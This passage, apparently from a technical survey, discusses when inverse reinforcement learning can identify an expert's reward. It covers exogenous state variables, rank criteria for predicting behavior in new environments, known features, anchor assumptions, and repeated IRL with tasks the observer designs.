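A second environment, a second discount factor or a known end date helps the observer identify the reward because the expert's actions then lead to different futures. None of them helps identify a part of the reward that the expert's actions never affect.

Take a commuter who decides each morning whether to cycle or take the train. The state is the day's weather, and nothing the commuter does changes tomorrow's. At a temperature of 1, these two rewards lead to the same behavior:

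| | Observed probability | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, cycle | 0.73 | 3 | 3 |
| Sunny, train | 0.27 | 2 | 2 |
| Rainy, cycle | 0.27 | 0 | 4 |
| Rainy, train | 0.73 | 1 | 5 |

A commuter with the true reward prefers sunny days and one with the rival reward prefers rainy days, but both make the same choices because their actions don't affect the future, as with the diner and the changing menus. This remains true if they move to a drier city.

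Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if, like the weather, its next value depends only on its current value and not on the expert's action or the rest of the state. It can still affect the rest of the state, and its transition probabilities can differ between environments. They prove in Corollary 6 that if every observed environment has such a variable, no number of experts determines the reward up to a constant.

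### Why the reward for weather stays hidden

Let $x$ be the exogenous variable and $f(x)$ any reward that depends on it alone. In environment $i$, with discount factor $\gamma_i$ and transition probabilities $P^i(x'|x)$ for the variable, let $\Phi^i(x)$ be the expected discounted total of $f$ from $x$ onward. By definition,

$$\Phi^i(x) - \gamma_i \sum_{x'} P^i(x'|x)\,\Phi^i(x') = f(x).$$

The left side is a shaping term in environment $i$, so adding $f$ to the reward leaves that expert's policy unchanged. The function $\Phi^i$ differs between environments, but $f$ is the same in all of them. Adding $f$ to any reward that fits the experts therefore gives another reward that fits, however many experts there are. If the variable takes $K$ values, $f$ has $K$ degrees of freedom, one of which is the usual additive constant.

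Rolland and colleagues prove the result with the rank test, by finding a second solution to the zero system. The argument above also covers a finite horizon. Every plan collects the same expected total of $f$, so an end date doesn't help identify $f$.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, had proved the matching result for optimal agents. If the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and a remainder, the value function splits the same way, and any policy optimal for the remainder is optimal for the whole. They wanted to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent that ignores the exogenous part has less noise to average out, unless that part offsets fluctuations in the remainder.

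The result covers only rewards that depend on the exogenous variable alone. The commuter's choices do show that cycling is worth 1 more than the train in the sun and 1 less in the rain.

### Payoffs that depend on a rival

A similar limit applies when a second player's moves affect the expert's reward. Liu and Lin (*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, 2026) study a firm deciding whether to enter a market while a rival makes its own decision. The rival's move isn't exogenous, because the rival responds to a state that the firm can influence. But the firm chooses without knowing that move, so its behavior depends only on payoffs averaged over the rival's possible moves.

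Suppose the firm gets a bonus of 1 in state 1 if the rival enters, and a bonus of 1 in state 2 if the rival stays out, whatever the firm itself does. If the rival enters half the time in both states, the average bonus is 0.5 in each. If it enters 25 percent of the time in state 1 and 75 percent in state 2, the average bonus is 0.25 in each. Under either rival policy, the average bonus is the same in both states, so the firm has no reason to steer toward one of them, and changing how its actions affect the state wouldn't reveal the bonus.

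The observer needs to see the firm facing more rival policies. With $M$ states and $B$ possible rival moves, a bonus of this kind has $MB$ unknown numbers, and each rival policy can eliminate at most $M-1$ of them. Liu and Lin prove that the observer needs at least $(MB-1)/(M-1)$ rival policies, rounded up, and that no number of transition laws can compensate for having fewer. In the example, the observer needs at least three. If the rival enters half the time in state 1 and a quarter in state 2, the average bonuses are 0.5 and 0.75, so the firm has a reason to prefer state 2.

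### When the hidden part matters

Forecasts don't require knowing $f$ as long as the expert cannot control the variable. Suppose the commuter also chooses each evening which of two towns to sleep in. While the towns have the same weather, we can't learn from this choice how the commuter values sun and rain. If one town becomes always sunny and the other always rainy, a commuter with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses the sunny town 86 percent of the time under the true reward and 14 percent under the rival reward. Observing how often the commuter chooses each town would distinguish the two rewards, but the weather would then no longer be exogenous.

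Dietterich and colleagues give the example of a cellular network controller that adjusts its settings to keep down the number of users with poor bandwidth, but has no influence over how many customers there are. An observer who infers a reward from the controller's behavior can add any bonus or penalty per customer, and the reward will still fit that behavior. If someone then trains a machine on the inferred reward and lets it set prices as well, it might attract customers or drive them away, depending on which of the fitting rewards the observer happened to pick.

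Forecasts can also fail without any new control if the reward depends on the next state. If the commuter must decide whether to carry an umbrella before knowing if it will rain, the choice reveals only the average payoff at the current odds of rain. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* concludes that, because of this ambiguity, such data can't guarantee transfer to a different environment.

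The hidden part matters for welfare too. A drier climate makes the commuter better off under the true reward and worse off under the rival, although the commuter behaves the same under both. This is a bigger gap than the usual unknown constant. Liu and Lin point out that knowing a player's payoff up to a constant is enough to predict its best responses but not its absolute welfare. That constant cancels when we compare the same person's welfare before and after a change, but a reward for the weather doesn't cancel if the weather changed.

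Economists often want both forecasts and welfare comparisons. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study of Danish car taxes by Gillingham and colleagues, who inferred preferences from car ownership under one tax regime and simulated others. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would make most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Forecasting who buys which car requires only the preferences that car purchases reveal. But one driver hardly affects the air in a city, so driving choices reveal almost nothing about how much a driver values cleaner air. If a reform also made the air cleaner, measuring its full benefits would require other evidence.

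### Predicting behavior in a third environment

An observer can sometimes forecast behavior correctly without being able to identify the reward, and can check in advance whether this is the case. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) makes the general point for economics that even when a model cannot be identified, what people would do under changed conditions may still be identifiable. For soft-optimal experts, Rolland and colleagues give an exact criterion for when such forecasts are possible.

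Let $M_{12}$ be the matrix of the rank test for the two observed environments, and $M_{123}$ the enlarged matrix that also includes the third. Theorem 11 of the paper states that every reward compatible with the first two experts gives the right policy in the third environment if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank} M_{123} = \operatorname{rank} M_{12} + |S|.$$

The third environment adds $|S|$ unknown values. If the rank rises by exactly $|S|$, the new equations determine those values and don't constrain the reward any further. If it rises by more, a third expert's behavior would rule out some rewards that fit the first two experts, so those rewards predict different behavior in the third environment.

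In the proof, each solution of the zero system for the first two environments is a change to the reward that is shaping in both, so neither observed expert would react to it. The matrix $I - \gamma_3 T^3_a$ is invertible, so each change has at most one matching value function in the third environment. The rank equation therefore holds exactly when every such change is also shaping in the third environment.

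Suppose the commuter's two towns share the same weather in both observed environments. The rank of $M_{12}$ is then 2, one short of the 3 that identification requires. If the third environment only changes this shared weather, the enlarged matrix has rank 4 = 2 + 2, and the forecast is right. If one town is sunny and the other rainy in the third environment, the rank is 5, and the forecast can be wrong. The observer can run this check without seeing anyone act in the third environment, because the matrices contain only transition probabilities and discount factors.

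Identifying the reward up to a constant is a stronger requirement than the prediction criterion, which requires the rank equation to hold for only one third environment. If the reward is known up to a constant, the only change left undetermined is adding a constant. That is shaping in every environment, so the rank equation holds for every third environment.

The rank criterion is necessary in a worst-case sense. When the ranks don't match, at least one reward that fits both experts leads to a suboptimal policy in the third environment. The observer's algorithm might still return a reward that gives a correct forecast, and the criterion doesn't show how large the error would be otherwise.

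According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an observer who wants correct forecasts across any full-dimensional set of transition laws has to identify the reward. Such a set contains some law along with every law sufficiently close to it. The laws under which the commuter can't influence the weather don't form such a set, because arbitrarily close to each of them are laws that give the commuter a little influence. Accordingly, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee transfer to arbitrary new transition laws only up to an irreducible bias.

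### Wind on a grid

In 2022, Rolland and colleagues tested the criterion in a windy version of their 10-by-10 gridworld. Each state combines the agent's square with one of four wind directions, which makes 400 states. After each move, the wind pushes the agent one square further. The simulation draws each new wind direction at random, whatever the agent does. The true reward depends on the square and the move but not on the wind, though one can't infer this from the experts' behavior.

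The experts acted under different wind distributions. Adding experts narrowed down the reward up to the fourth, and further experts did not narrow it any more. The reward was still not fully determined, but a reward recovered from four experts produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four is linked to the number of wind directions.

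Counting the free numbers supports this. Suppose the experts share a discount factor and differ only in their wind distributions. With one expert, all 400 values of a function of square and wind are free. A second expert adds the condition that the function's averages over the two wind distributions differ by the same amount on all 100 squares. That removes 99 free numbers and leaves 301. A third and a fourth distribution leave 202 and 103, as long as none of the four is a weighted combination of the others.

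Each remaining function is the sum of a function of the square and a function of the wind, so it has 100 + 4 − 1 = 103 free parameters. These functions satisfy the condition for every wind distribution, so a fifth expert would not rule any of them out, and the forecast holds for any wind distribution. The forecast could still fail if the wind pushed the agent two squares instead of one.

### A firm that takes productivity as given

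Rolland and colleagues also used a model of corporate investment that they call Strebulaev-Whited, after Ilya Strebulaev and Toni Whited, who described it in 2012. A firm's state consists of its capital and its productivity. Each period the firm chooses how much to invest, which adds to the capital left after depreciation. Productivity tends to persist but is subject to random shocks, and investment doesn't affect it. Capital and productivity each have 20 levels, which gives 400 states, and the firm chooses among 20 investment rates.

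The two observed environments differ only in the size of the shocks, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The matrix has rank 552, but identification requires 799, so 248 numbers remain free instead of one. Nineteen of the extra ones are rewards for productivity itself. Another 19 come from shaping with a function of capital alone, which works in both environments because investment turns into capital the same way in each.

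Rolland and colleagues then tried a third environment with a standard deviation of 0.6. The rank equation holds there, and the policy computed from the recovered reward matches the one computed from the true reward. So an observer can predict how the firm would invest in a far more volatile economy without knowing its reward. (Restricting the reward to combinations of three known accounting quantities also makes it identifiable.) This prediction depends on the firm having no control over its productivity. If the firm could raise its productivity through research, the rewards that fit its behavior could imply different amounts of research.

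### Predicting a third discount factor

When two discount factors in one environment don't identify the reward, the observer can add an undetectable reward built from a non-constant function $u$ of the next state whose average, $h(s)$, is the same whatever the expert does in $s$. For an expert with a third discount factor $\gamma_3$, shaping accounts for all of this addition except

$$(\gamma_3-\gamma_1)(\gamma_3-\gamma_2)\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,h(s').$$

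If this leftover term can change the third expert's choices, the forecast can be wrong.

Rolland and colleagues prove that the forecast is right for any third discount factor if some action $a_0$ has a transition matrix that commutes with all the others. This means that taking $a_0$ and then $a$ leads to the same probabilities over states as taking them in the opposite order. Since the average of $u$ is $h$ under every action, commuting gives

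$$T_a h = T_a T_{a_0} u = T_{a_0} T_a u = T_{a_0} h.$$

So the average of $h$ doesn't depend on the action either, and repeating the argument shows the same for every later step. The expert can't influence the expected value of $u$ at any future date, so the leftover term doesn't affect its choices. An action that always leaves the state unchanged commutes with every other action, so the result covers every environment with such an action.

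Prediction can work even when actions don't commute. In a gridworld, moving right and then left from the right-hand edge ends one square in, while moving left and then right ends back at the edge. Yet in the windy gridworld, two discount factors were enough to predict the policy at a third.

Without commuting, though, the forecast can fail. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions:

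| Current state | Next state after the first action | Next state after the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% state 1, 20% state 2, 30% state 3 | 30% state 1, 40% state 2, 30% state 3 |
| 2 | 30% state 1, 50% state 2, 20% state 3 | 70% state 1, 10% state 2, 20% state 3 |
| 3 | 50% state 2, 50% state 3 | 40% state 1, 10% state 2, 50% state 3 |

In every row, the action has no effect on the chance of being in state 3 at the next step. But it does affect the chance of being there two steps ahead, because it shifts probability between states 1 and 2, and state 1 leads to state 3 more often than state 2 does. From state 1, this two-step chance is 0.34 under the first action and 0.32 under the second. For any three different discount factors, $M_{12}$ has rank 4 and $M_{123}$ has rank 8, where the criterion requires 7.

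The size of the error depends on the third discount factor. With observed discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the weight on the leftover term is −0.04 at 0.7 and 0.45 at 0. Adding 100 times the undetectable reward for this $u$ (1 in state 3, 0 elsewhere) leaves both observed experts' behavior unchanged. But an expert with discount factor 0, who ignores the future and was indifferent between the two actions before the change, would take the first one 71 percent of the time in state 1 and 14 percent in state 2.

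## Known features, sparse rewards and other restrictions on the reward

An observer who can't find more environments can narrow down the reward by assuming, for example, that it depends only on the state. A more flexible assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, so that only the weights are unknown. Features are quantities the observer can calculate for every state and action, such as a firm's sales or a driver's speed.

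In the two-state world, suppose the observer assumes that the expert receives a reward of $w$ per step in state 1 and loses $c$ for every move. With the original expert's policy at a discount factor of 0.5, the reward formula gives four equations in four unknowns (the two weights and the two state values). The only solution has $w = 1$ and $c = 0$, so one policy in one environment determines the whole reward, including its constant.

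Suppose instead that an expert earns 1 for staying in state 1 and nothing otherwise. It stays in state 1 with probability 0.79 and in state 2 with probability 0.41. No choice of $w$ and $c$ describes its reward, but the equations still have a solution, $w = 1.5$ and $c = 0.5$, which fits the behavior perfectly. If this expert stopped caring about the future, it would be indifferent between staying in state 2 and leaving, but the observer would predict that it stays 62 percent of the time.

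Observing the expert at a discount factor of 0 would reveal the mistake. If the reward were a cost per move, the expert would stay equally often in both states, but it stays 73 percent of the time in state 1 and 50 percent in state 2. The features let the observer identify the reward without a second environment, but a second environment is still useful for testing the features.

### The rank test with features

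Let there be $d$ features, none of which is a combination of the others, and let $f_a$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ lists their values when the expert takes action $a$ there. The reward for action $a$ is then $f_a w$, with $w$ now a list of $d$ weights. For two soft-optimal experts, Theorem 7 of Rolland and colleagues uses the matrix

$$M_f = \begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} & 0 \\ \vdots & \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} & 0 \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & 0 & f_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & 0 & f_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

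The upper half is the matrix $M$ from the original rank test and requires the two experts' formulas to give the same reward. The lower half requires that reward to be a weighted sum of the features.

Up to signs, each solution of $M_f x = 0$ gives a change to the weights that amounts to shaping in both environments, so it changes neither expert's policy. Every nonzero solution changes the weights, because each $I - \gamma_i T^i_a$ is invertible and the values would have to be zero if the reward did not change. Since $M_f$ has $2|S|+d$ columns, there are $2|S|+d-\operatorname{rank}(M_f)$ independent ways to change the weights without changing either policy.

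If some combination of the features equals 1 for every state and action, adding a constant to the reward never changes the policies. The rank is then at most $2|S|+d-1$, and when it reaches that number the policies determine the reward up to a constant. If no combination of the features gives a nonzero constant, adding one to the reward produces a reward that the features cannot express. The rank can then reach $2|S|+d$, in which case the policies determine the reward exactly.

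The constant comes from the assumption, since the behavior gives no information about it. In the two-state example, both features are zero when the expert stays in state 2, so the observer assumes that staying there earns nothing. An expert who earns 3 per step in state 1 and 2 in state 2 acts just like the original expert, so the observer would still report rewards of 1 and 0.

A reward with few features may still be impossible to identify. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares the number of weights with the $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent probabilities in a policy, but this comparison is only a rough guide. The commuter's reward for sunny weather has only one feature, yet its weight can't be identified from any number of environments.

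The same substitution works for a finite horizon. The 2024 paper by Shehab and colleagues builds known features into its linear equations for a single soft-optimal expert. The time steps of one run play the role that separate environments play in $M_f$. In the paper's 5-by-5 gridworld, two features would replace 100 unknown rewards with two weights, cutting the total number of unknowns from 475 to 377.

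### Three features of a firm

Rolland and colleagues tried their feature test on the investment model, where the original rank test left 248 numbers free. They assumed that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of its sales, the capital left after depreciation, and its investment. The true weights are 1, 1 and −1. With 400 states and three features, the matrix has 2 × 400 + 3 = 803 columns. Its rank is also 803, and the recovered reward matched the true one exactly.

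Restricting the reward to three features thus settles what the two experts' behavior left open, partly by ruling out possibilities for which there is no evidence either way. For example, a firm that also valued high productivity for its own sake would invest in the same way, and the observer would find the same three weights. The two experts supply 16,000 equations for 803 unknowns, so many wrong choices of features would fit poorly, but omitting a reward that never affects behavior would not worsen the fit.

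The same goes for a fixed cost that the firm pays every period whatever it does. If the observer added a constant as a fourth feature, the matrix would have 804 columns and its rank could be at most 803, so the weight on the constant would stay unknown.

There is also a problem with the weights on capital and investment. In the model's equations, the capital left after depreciation and the new investment add up to next period's capital. Let $k$ be current capital, $\delta$ the depreciation rate and $i$ investment. Shaping with $b$ times current capital then adds

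$$bk - \gamma b\big[(1-\delta)k + i\big] = b\Big(\frac{1}{1-\delta} - \gamma\Big)(1-\delta)k \;-\; \gamma b\, i$$

to the reward, which only changes the weights on two of the features. For example, take a discount factor of 0.9, a depreciation rate of 10 percent and $b = 1$. The weight on remaining capital rises from 1 to 1.21, and the cost of investment rises from 1 to 1.9. Each unit of investment costs 0.9 more today and brings in 0.9 more, after discounting, over the life of the capital, so the firm invests as before. This holds however large the shocks to productivity are, so comparing environments that differ only in their shocks can't reveal the change.

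By this argument the rank should be at most 802. The reported 803 presumably comes from the simulation, which has only 20 levels of capital, so next period's capital doesn't always equal the exact sum. This discrepancy is a weak basis for identification with real data. An observer could determine the remaining weight by knowing the market price of investment or by watching two firms with different discount factors.

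### A policy known to earn nothing

An observer who does not know the relevant features may still know the average reward of one policy in each state. This condition comes from *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025). The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists the special case where that average is zero in every state as a way to find the whole reward from a single environment.

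Economists had long used a special case in which the observer knows the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. A policy that mixes actions can satisfy the broader condition even when no single action does. For example, if the two sides of a bet have rewards of 1 and −1, choosing a side by coin flip earns zero on average, so the observer knows the average reward without knowing which side the expert prefers.

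Let $\nu$ be the policy that earns nothing. Averaging the reward formula over its actions and solving for the values gives

$$v(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t \lambda \log \pi(a_t|s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

To find $v(s)$, the observer imagines following $\nu$ from state $s$ and adds up the expert's log-probabilities for the actions taken, with discounting. Substituting $v$ into the reward formula gives the reward.

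One known policy is enough because behavior already shows how all policies compare in the observed environment. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the behavior gives the same differences between the total rewards of policies, because shaping adds the same amount, $v(s_0)$, to each total. In the two-state world with a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that starts in state 1 and always stays earns 2 in total, and one that always switches earns 1.333. Under the rival reward $\log \pi$, the totals are −0.948 and −1.615. The difference is 0.667 in both cases. So the rival reward still compares policies correctly while the environment stays the same, although it gives bad forecasts when the environment changes. Only the overall level of the totals remains undetermined, and knowing a policy that earns nothing fixes that level.

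The two-state expert satisfies no such condition, because every action in state 1 earns 1. An observer who wrongly assumes that staying earns 0 in both states infers that leaving state 1 earns −1 and leaving state 2 earns 1. This reward reproduces the expert's policy at a discount factor of 0.5, but at a discount factor of 0 it gives a probability of 0.73 that the expert stays in state 1, when the true probability is 0.5.

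A wrong anchor assumption does not worsen the fit, because the assumption removes exactly as many unknowns as one policy leaves free. Some reward therefore satisfies it and fits the behavior, whatever the expert does. The survey calls the assumption "far from innocuous". It is easier to defend when the expert can quit. The survey describes a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialized fiction, which set the reward for abandoning a story to zero, both at that moment and afterwards. Rewards for reading on are then relative to quitting, though this still rules out a reader who feels regret or relief at stopping.

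### Preferring simple rewards

An observer can rank the rewards that fit the behavior instead of excluding some of them. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the observer starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates it on the expert's behavior. According to the survey, Ramachandran and Amir showed in 2007 that the method of Ng and Russell, which picks the reward that separates the expert's policy most widely from others, amounts to starting with a preference for sparse rewards, where most entries are zero. If two rewards produce the same behavior, watching the expert for longer never changes their relative odds, so the initial probabilities decide between them.

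The 2025 paper by Shehab and colleagues applies the idea to a soft-optimal expert with a known end date whose reward may change at every step. Here a sparse reward is one that changes only a few times. The algorithm described earlier works backward, makes each period as long as possible, and finds its start by bisection, so the number of linear systems it solves grows only with the logarithm of the horizon.

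Extending each period as far as possible might seem risky, since a choice made for a later period could make an earlier one harder to explain. Shaping shows that it can't. If a single reward explains a period when the values at its end are $V$, then another explains it when they are $V + h$, for any function $h$ of the state. We only need to add $h(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)h(s')$ to the reward at every step of the period. (The paper's proof changes the reward at the last step only, so the reward would no longer be constant over the period. The shaping argument repairs the proof.)

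However, the same argument shows that finding the fewest changes doesn't always identify the rewards. If the last period is too short to determine its own reward, different choices for it lead to different rewards in all the earlier periods. The timing of the changes can also be ambiguous. Counting back from the end, the algorithm places each change at least as early as any other reward that fits does, so the true change may have come later.

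For experts whose tastes drift gradually, the paper instead assumes that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features and that only the weights change. The observer knows neither the weights nor the features. The rewards form a matrix with one column per step and one row per state-action pair, and the rank of this matrix is the number of features needed. The aim is to find a reward that fits the observed behavior and makes this rank as low as possible. The rank test uses a different matrix, made up of transition probabilities, and requires its rank to be high.

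Minimizing the rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimize the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This is a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. Unlike the algorithm for fewest changes, this method has not been proven to reach the lowest possible rank. The paper also doesn't prove that the lowest-rank reward is the true one.

In their experiment, an agent makes 50 decisions in a 5-by-5 grid. It values a home cell and a water cell, and the weights it puts on them drift at random. The method recovered the two features more cleanly than an earlier one, dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, but the earlier method used far fewer demonstrations because it scales poorly. Many pairs of features describe the same rewards, so the researchers aligned the recovered pair with the true pair before comparing them. An observer of a real expert couldn't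 do this.

They then computed the policies that the learned rewards imply in two new grids, one with walls and one with "sticky" cells where every action leaves the agent in place with probability 0.8. The scores below are log-likelihoods of the behavior of an agent with the true reward, so higher is better.

| Source of the policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
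| Lowest nuclear norm | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One reward for all steps | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The reward with the lowest nuclear norm comes close to the true one in both grids. The method with one reward for all steps was given the true features, but its forecasts were worse than those from reusing the old policy. Here, wrongly assuming that the reward never changes did more harm than not knowing the features, although the comparison covers only one small world whose reward really did have two features.

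## Repeated inverse reinforcement learning with freely chosen tasks

An observer who can choose the expert's next task can collect evidence about the reward instead of relying on assumptions about features. The amount of evidence needed depends on how freely the observer can design tasks, and the strongest results apply when the observer can design any task.

Amin and colleagues model an expert who maximizes the sum of a personal reward $\theta$, which stays the same across tasks, and a task reward $R$, which the observer knows. For example, a person might fetch coffee, drive to the office and talk to colleagues during a working day. Each activity has its own goal, but the person cares about health, money and moral rules in the same way throughout.

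In the earlier parking example, one task shows only whether the driver's lasting reward for boxing in another car is above or below a certain number, but further tasks can narrow the range. If the driver turns down a parking reward of 1.5 but accepts one of 2.5, the lasting reward must be between −2.5 and −1.5, and a third task with a parking reward of 2 would halve that range.

A task consists of a starting distribution, transition probabilities and a task reward. All tasks share the same states, actions and discount factor. Rewards depend only on the state, and the expert receives them on entering it. Amin and colleagues assume that $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1 in every state and, as before, is 0 in one reference state. From each demonstration the observer learns the discounted share of time that the expert spends in each state. The observer does not learn the full policy, which also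 includes choices in states the expert never reaches.

### One search in every state at once

Amin and colleagues prove that an observer who can choose the tasks can find $\theta$ to within $\epsilon$ in every state, using a number of tasks that grows as $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The proof uses the same environment for every task and changes only the task reward, which is always 0 in the reference state. The expert starts in a random state other than the reference state. In every such state, one action keeps the expert there and the other moves it to the reference state, which it cannot leave.

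An expert who starts in state $s$ and stays forever collects

$$(\theta(s)+R(s))(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots) = \frac{\theta(s)+R(s)}{1-\gamma},$$

while one who leaves at once collects 0. Staying for a while and then leaving gives a total between the two. An optimal expert therefore stays if $\theta(s)+R(s)$ is positive and leaves if it is negative. No other state leads to $s$, so the expert spends time there only if it chooses to stay. The observer can read off from the shares of time whether $\theta(s)$ is above or below $-R(s)$, for every state at once.

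The observer then runs a binary search, setting $-R(s)$ to the middle of the range that remains for $\theta(s)$. Here are the first four tasks for state A, where the true lasting reward is 0.3, and state B, where it is −0.6:

| Task | Task reward in A | Expert in A | Range left for A | Task reward in B | Expert in B | Range left for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | stays | 0 to 1 | 0 | leaves | −1 to 0 |
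| 2 | −0.5 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | leaves | −1 to −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | stays | −0.75 to −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625 | stays | −0.625 to −0.5 |

After $n$ tasks, each range is $2/2^n$ wide, so its midpoint is off by at most $2^{-n}$. Seven tasks bring this error below 0.01. For state A, the range after seven tasks is 0.297 to 0.3125, and its midpoint is 0.305.

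A world with a thousand states also needs only seven tasks, because each task makes the expert choose in every state. However, the theorem gives the number of tasks, not the time needed to observe them. Each run starts in one state and reveals one choice, so the seven tasks take at least about 7,000 runs.

The observer can use the estimated reward in any other task. For any plan, the estimated and true rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$ per step, so the plan that is best under the estimate has a true reward at most $2\epsilon$ per step below that of the best plan.

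Knowing the task reward also lets the observer identify a lasting reward that is zero everywhere. An expert with this reward has no preference in the first task but follows the task reward from the second task on, so the search converges to 0 in every state. The observer doesn't need to know the discount factor, because staying gives the same reward at every step and discounting doesn't change the sign of the total.

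The search takes several tasks because an optimal expert reveals only whether a sum is positive. One task in this environment would be enough if the expert were soft-optimal with a known temperature and the observer knew the expert's exact action probabilities. Staying and leaving link every state to the reference state, and Cao and colleagues showed that under this condition one policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant.

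### Changing only the transitions

In 2016, Amin and Singh gave an algorithm that uses no task reward and changes only the transition dynamics. It can find the reward only up to scale and shift, so it estimates a rescaled reward that is 0 in the lowest-reward state and 1 in the highest-reward state.

The observer first looks for the best state. It divides the states into pairs and gives the expert two actions, one that stays and one that switches to the other state in the pair, so that each pair becomes a copy of the two-state world. Whichever state the expert settles in is at least as good as its partner, at any discount factor. The observer pairs up the states the expert settled in, builds a new environment from them, and repeats until one state is left. It finds the worst state in a similar way, by keeping the other state of each pair. Each search takes about $\log_2 d$ experiments for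 $d$ states.

In the second stage, the expert can never leave the best or the worst state. In every other state it can stay or gamble, moving to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The gamble gives an average rescaled reward of $1-\alpha$ per step, so the state's rescaled reward is at most $1-\alpha$ if the expert gambles and at least $1-\alpha$ if it stays. For a state with rescaled reward 0.3, the observer would set $\alpha$ to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625 in turn. The expert gambles, stays and gambles, which places the reward between 0.25 and 0.375. As before, the observer can search in all states at once, with a separate $\alpha$ for each.

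The total is on the order of $\log(d/\epsilon)$ experiments. With 100 states and an error below 0.01, the observer needs 20 experiments, seven for each tournament and six for the gambles. The observer could reduce this to 13 by running both tournaments in the same environments, because the winners and losers of the first round are different states.

### The likeness to the standard gamble

Health economists use a very similar procedure, the standard gamble, to measure how good or bad a state of health is. They ask a person to choose between living in that state for certain and a treatment that restores full health with probability $p$ and otherwise causes immediate death. They then vary $p$ until the person is indifferent. That value of $p$ is the state's utility, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. In an example from *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*,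 a person indifferent at 0.8 gives the state a utility of 0.8. Full health and death correspond to the best and worst states. Amin and Singh acknowledge the long history of such methods in economics, but their observer only watches behavior and never asks questions.

Both procedures assume that people value a gamble at the average of its outcomes, and there is good evidence that many don't. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, used a standard gamble with four successive choices, each of which narrowed down $p$, on 99 students in Rotterdam. They found considerable loss aversion, meaning that losses weigh more than equal gains, and also that the students distorted probabilities. They give a corrected formula that assumes people judge the gamble as a gain or loss relative to the certain state. If we leave out the distortion of probabilities and let $\ell$ be the weight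 of a loss relative to a gain, the formula reduces to

$$u = \frac{p}{p+\ell(1-p)}.$$

For a person who counts losses double, indifference at $p=0.8$ implies a utility of 0.67, not 0.8. Such an expert would turn down gambles that are worth taking on average, so Amin and Singh's search would rate most states too highly relative to the best and worst ones. The search would not reveal this error. The students made hypothetical choices about their health, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The 2017 algorithm avoids distorted probabilities because both of its options are certain.

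### Environments nobody can build

Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic that an observer could influence an expert's environment arbitrarily, and Amin and colleagues call the free choice of tasks a strong assumption. In the 2016 paper's example, an experimenter can add walls to a mouse's maze but can't give the mouse an action that takes it from a bottom corner to a top one. The gambles would require more than that, such as a single move that takes the mouse to the best square 37.5 percent of the time and to the worst square otherwise.

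The 2017 algorithm needs only one environment, but that environment is just as artificial. A driver would have to be able to box in a neighbor forever, or leave for the reference state in a single step. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes changes that people can easily make, such as moving objects, adding obstacles, or having someone drive a different car at a different time of day, and accordingly lets the observer choose only from a fixed set of environments.

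An observer who can't change the transitions may still be able to choose the task rewards. Amin and colleagues show that what the observer can then learn about $\theta$ depends on how much the expert controls. Each policy spends some discounted share of time in each state. If some combination of these shares is the same for every policy, no task reward can reveal the matching part of $\theta$. For example, paying the commuter from the earlier example for sunny days wouldn't change the commuter's behavior, because the commuter can't affect the weather.

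If no such combination exists, apart from the sum of all the shares, which is always 1, Amin and colleagues prove that suitable task rewards do identify $\theta$. The guaranteed error is inversely proportional to a score for how much the lists differ in the direction where they differ least. Their bound on the number of tasks now depends on the number of states, growing as $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states other than the reference state. The theorem guarantees only that a good sequence of task rewards exists, but gives no method for finding it, and it assumes that ties break in a convenient way.

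### An expert in a strange place

Both algorithms assume that the expert acts optimally as soon as it enters a new environment, so it must already know where every action leads and have worked out the best plan. A mouse in a new maze has to explore first, so its early moves reflect what it has yet to learn as well as what it wants.

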